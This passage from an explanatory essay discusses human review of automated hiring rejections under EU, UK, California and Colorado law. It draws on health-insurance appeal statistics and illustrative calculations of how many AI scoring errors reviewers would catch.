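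Ruth can show her loss more easily than its cause. The recruiter had already chosen to interview her, but the employer can say that a person read her file and decided. Her best answer is the log, which suggests that the output changed the recruiter's mind. If the three interviewees with less than three years of paid supervision were all men, that might support a claim of intentional discrimination, although the recruiter's first decision to interview Ruth would count against it.

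Inside the company, the fair response to Ruth's case starts with the director who approved the system, with its untested score and three-minute reviews. The recruiter should explain her second note and may need training. If she is the only person to face consequences, the next recruiter will work under the same conditions.

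## Human review after an automated decision

Nobody read Nadia's file before the employer rejected her, but a person could still read it if she asked. The main alternative to involving a person in every case is to let the AI decide first, then have a human reviewer decide afresh for anyone who objects.

### Rights to a review, and their limits

#### The EU and the UK

Article 22(3) of the GDPR requires an organisation that makes a solely automated decision under the contract or consent exception to let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If a national law authorises the automation instead, that law must contain its own safeguards. Under the Working Party's guidelines, someone who reviews a decision afterwards should do much the same as a reviewer who acts before it, and should also consider anything the applicant submits. The organisation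 normally has one month to respond and can take two more if requests are complex or numerous. Article 22(3) doesn't specify whether the reviewer must start afresh or may start from the AI's score.

Offering a review does not make an unlawful automated decision lawful. Under the GDPR, the employer with 500 applications probably can't rely on the contract exception, so it could not make the 460 rejections lawful by promising to reread any that applicants contest. In the UK, it generally could reject applicants this way, because the new law permits such decisions if the employer provides similar safeguards.

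#### California's opt-out or appeal

California's privacy rules let a covered business choose between allowing people to opt out of an automated decision and allowing them to appeal it afterwards to a human reviewer with authority to overturn it, as Zweifel-Keegan explains. An employer that offers the opt-out needs another way to assess those applicants and must describe it in the notice it gives them beforehand. It must also provide at least two ways to opt out, according to the National Law Review. Many employers will probably find the appeal cheaper, because any applicant might opt out but only rejected applicants have a reason to appeal.

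Some employers won't have to offer either, because the rules make an exception for hiring decisions if the employer uses the system solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the system works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. A test of programming skill might qualify, but a score that also predicts how long someone will stay is harder to describe as a measure of ability.

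The exception would not cover the scoring in the hiring example if its penalty for employment gaps is unlawful. But the employer is the first to judge whether the penalty is lawful. If it wrongly concludes that the exception applies, Nadia gets no appeal, and she would need evidence of discrimination to show that she should have had one.

#### Colorado's review on request

The Colorado General Assembly gave people a right to human review and reconsideration after an adverse decision that AI materially influenced. Nadia could use it, and so could Ruth unless the employer proved that its recruiter had decided independently. The Act requires a reviewer who has authority to approve, modify or override the decision and who:

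- considers the relevant primary evidence that is available, which here means the application itself;
- has training in how to conduct the review;
- does not default to the system's output;
- has enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

The Act's right to correct factual errors does not extend to scores or predictions, so a review is more use to Nadia.

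Staney reports that under rules the attorney general adopted in November, the employer must confirm a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. AI "may not assist" in the review, so the employer can't have a language model reread Nadia's application and draft the reply. The reviewer still has to understand the original score, so the ban presumably doesn't stop her from looking at it. An employer that wants a fresh decision should have the reviewer record her own view of the application before she sees the score.

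The August draft from the Colorado Department of Law contained the same ban, but it allowed some reviews to consist of repairing the system and rerunning the decision. In one of its examples, a shop's AI system refuses a customer a store card. The reviewer finds that the system worked properly and that the customer's credit score was too low, and does not have to examine the underlying evidence. Nadia's complaint is about how the scoring was designed to work, but an employer that copied this approach could tell her that it had worked as designed.

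The draft took a different approach to complaints that the system had used the wrong factors. The reviewer would probably consider any further evidence the applicant sent and whether it changed the outcome. Nadia should therefore say in her request that the system penalised a gap that has no bearing on the job, and attach evidence of what she can do. The draft also required the reviewer's reasons to address that evidence, not just repeat how the system generally works. Later revisions may have removed or changed these details.

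#### When a review is not "commercially reasonable"

Colorado employers must provide human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law*, a bulletin from the employment law firm Littler, suggests that if a tool may not be worth adopting once the employer must also run a separate human review process, the employer may reasonably claim that providing reviews is not commercially reasonable. The employer could instead avoid those costs by not buying the tool. Littler's argument would also have an odd result, since the less money a tool saved, the easier it would be for an employer to refuse to review its decisions.

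The August draft would have required the employer to prove its claim with specific evidence. The factors included the harm to the applicant, whether it was reversible, the employer's size, the cost of the review and the availability of qualified reviewers. The draft presumed a review to be reasonable when a decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need. Its examples concerned housing, and a single rejected job application might not qualify.

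Setting up a review process also takes time. AFSA's *Comment Letter Colorado ADMT Proposed Rules* (2026), from a lenders' trade association, argues that nobody can responsibly find and train reviewers, give them access to the evidence and build the record-keeping within weeks. It asks for nine to twelve months without enforcement against companies acting in good faith. The Chamber of Commerce wanted at least twelve months. Crenshaw writes that the department instead said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations", a statement that does not bind it in later cases. The court order in xAI's lawsuit gives companies more time for now, though nobody knows how much.

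### How many people appeal, and how many succeed

The best figures on how people use such rights come from health insurance in the United States. Medicare Advantage plans, private plans mainly for people over 65, often require doctors to get approval before treatment. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million of these requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers overturned about 81% of the appealed decisions, at least partly.

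Appeals were much rarer in plans bought through HealthCare.gov. KFF's analysis of 2023 data found that customers appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims, and that insurers upheld 56% of the denials customers appealed. Both sets of figures mix automated and human decisions, so they show how people use a right of appeal but not how often an AI is wrong.

The 81% figure is a poor estimate of how many of all the Medicare Advantage refusals were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, and a doctor may win an appeal by sending a document that was missing the first time. A 2022 report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services gives a better estimate, because its reviewers examined a random sample of refusals from one week in 2019. They concluded that 13% of the refused requests for prior approval had met Medicare's coverage rules.

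Appeals may correct a good share of the errors even when few people appeal. According to KFF's figures, insurers overturned about nine of every 100 refusals in 2024, not far below the inspector general's figure of 13. But subtracting one from the other wouldn't show how many errors remain, because the figures come from different years and some of the nine were probably reasonable refusals given the documents the insurer had at the time.

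A weak case is not the only reason people don't appeal. In a survey published in 2024 by the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, fewer than half of the insured adults who suspected a billing error had challenged it. The most common reason for not challenging it was that they didn't know they could, especially among younger people and those on low incomes. This supports Huq's suspicion that who asks for a review depends partly on social advantage.

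Organisations can also plan on most people not appealing. ProPublica reported in 2023 that the insurer Cigna used software to flag claims for refusal, and that its doctors then signed the refusals in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. In one document, the company estimated that only 5% of people would appeal. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of the system.

### Why hiring may differ

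A patient who loses an appeal may face a large bill or go without treatment, and often has a doctor who can argue the case. A rejected applicant can apply elsewhere, has no professional to help her, and may worry that complaining will hurt her chances with the same employer later. These differences suggest applicants would ask for reviews less often than patients appeal. But a rejection email with a link to a review makes asking very easy, and applicants who use AI to write applications could also use it to write requests. If all 460 people asked, the employer would be back to reading 460 files and would have to finish by a deadline.

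Success also means something different in hiring. An insurer can compare one patient's request with the coverage rules, and approving it does not take treatment away from another patient. The employer has only 20 interview slots, so a reviewer needs to know whether Nadia is a better candidate than someone who already has one. Her file alone can't settle that, so the reviewer should read it alongside some of the weakest applications that reached the interview stage, without knowing which one is hers.

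The largest difference is time. In Colorado, an employer can take 30 days to send the rejection notice and another 45 to finish the review. If Nadia takes a week to reply, the answer could arrive 82 days after the decision, and the manager may have hired someone weeks earlier. The August draft required employers to suspend the adverse outcome during a review "where possible", but few employers would leave a post empty for that long. A review that succeeds after the job is filled can't give Nadia a chance at it, though it can still give her reasons and get the scoring fixed.

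An employer can avoid much of this problem by working faster than the law requires. It could notify the 460 on the day the AI scores them, give them a week to ask for a review, and keep two of the 20 interview slots open until the reviewer has finished. The legal deadline would still apply to requests that arrived later.

### Reading 23 files or 460

Suppose 5% of the 460 applicants ask for a review, which is between the two appeal rates in health insurance. The reviewer then has 23 files to read, which takes 69 minutes at three minutes each. Reading all 460 would take 23 hours, so the employer saves almost 22 hours. It could instead spend an hour on each of the 23 applicants in the time it would take to read all 460 files.

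Because of this saving, nobody reads 437 of the 460 applications. Suppose the AI was wrong about 46 of the 460 applicants, or one in ten, and those 46 were about four times as likely as the others to ask for a review. About seven of them would be among the 23 who asked. The employer's records would not show that the AI was wrong about the other 39.

Whether reading everything would be better depends on the reviewer. The next table compares two invented reviewers. The first is the recruiter from the earlier calculation, who corrects 50% of the AI's mistakes but changes 10% of its correct decisions. The second is more careful, correcting 80% of the mistakes and changing 2% of the correct decisions.

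| Human review | Mistakes left with the original recruiter | Mistakes left with the careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 46 |
| The 23 who ask | 44 | 41 |
| All 460 | 64 | 17 |

The original recruiter does more harm than good if she reads everything, because the AI is wrong about only one applicant in ten and her review helps only when it is wrong more than one time in six. Among the people who ask for a review, it is wrong about nearly one in three, so reviewing them helps a little. Waiting for objections has a real advantage here because applicants help find the mistakes, but only if people with good cases are more likely to ask. If they were no more likely than anyone else, this recruiter would slightly increase the number of mistakes even by reading only the 23.

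The careful reviewer removes 29 mistakes if she reads every file, but only about five if she reads just the contested ones. An employer with such a reviewer therefore leaves about 24 more mistakes in place by waiting for people to complain, though the reviewer may well need more than three minutes per file to be that careful.

Other methods would find some of the hidden mistakes more easily. The reviewer could spend another 69 minutes reading the files of 23 more people, chosen at random from the 437 who did not ask for a review. That sample would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of the 39 hidden mistakes. Rescoring everyone without the penalty for gaps, as the investigator did, would be a better way to find the mistakes that penalty caused.

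### Whether a later review makes the decision human

A later review does not turn the AI's rejection into a human decision. Nobody had weighed Nadia's case when the rejection took effect, and someone who reads her file a month later can't have influenced it. The ICO's test gives the same result because it depends on whether a person could affect the outcome beforehand. The 437 who never ask for a review don't get a human decision even later.

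The review itself can be a human decision. If the reviewer reads Nadia's application, is free to offer her an interview and gives her own reasons, she has decided Nadia's case even if she confirms the rejection. If she checks only that the software ran correctly, the decision is still the AI's.

A defender of full automation might compare the 437 applicants with people who lose a lawsuit by default. When a defendant doesn't respond, a court can often give judgment without examining the whole dispute, and the judgment is still the court's. This is a good argument that the employer must answer for every rejection, even uncontested ones, but it doesn't show that anyone considered the applicants. The comparison also depends on the applicants having known they could object, and evidence from health insurance suggests that many people don't know this.

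The employer can narrow the gap by delaying the effect of the AI's output. If it tells the 460 that they will be rejected in a week unless they ask for a review, the 23 who ask get a human decision before they lose anything. The other 437 still receive solely automated decisions, though they had a chance to prevent them. The employer can be answerable to all 460 under either arrangement if it can explain each score, has someone with the power to change the result, and acts on what it learns from the reviews about people who didn't ask for one.
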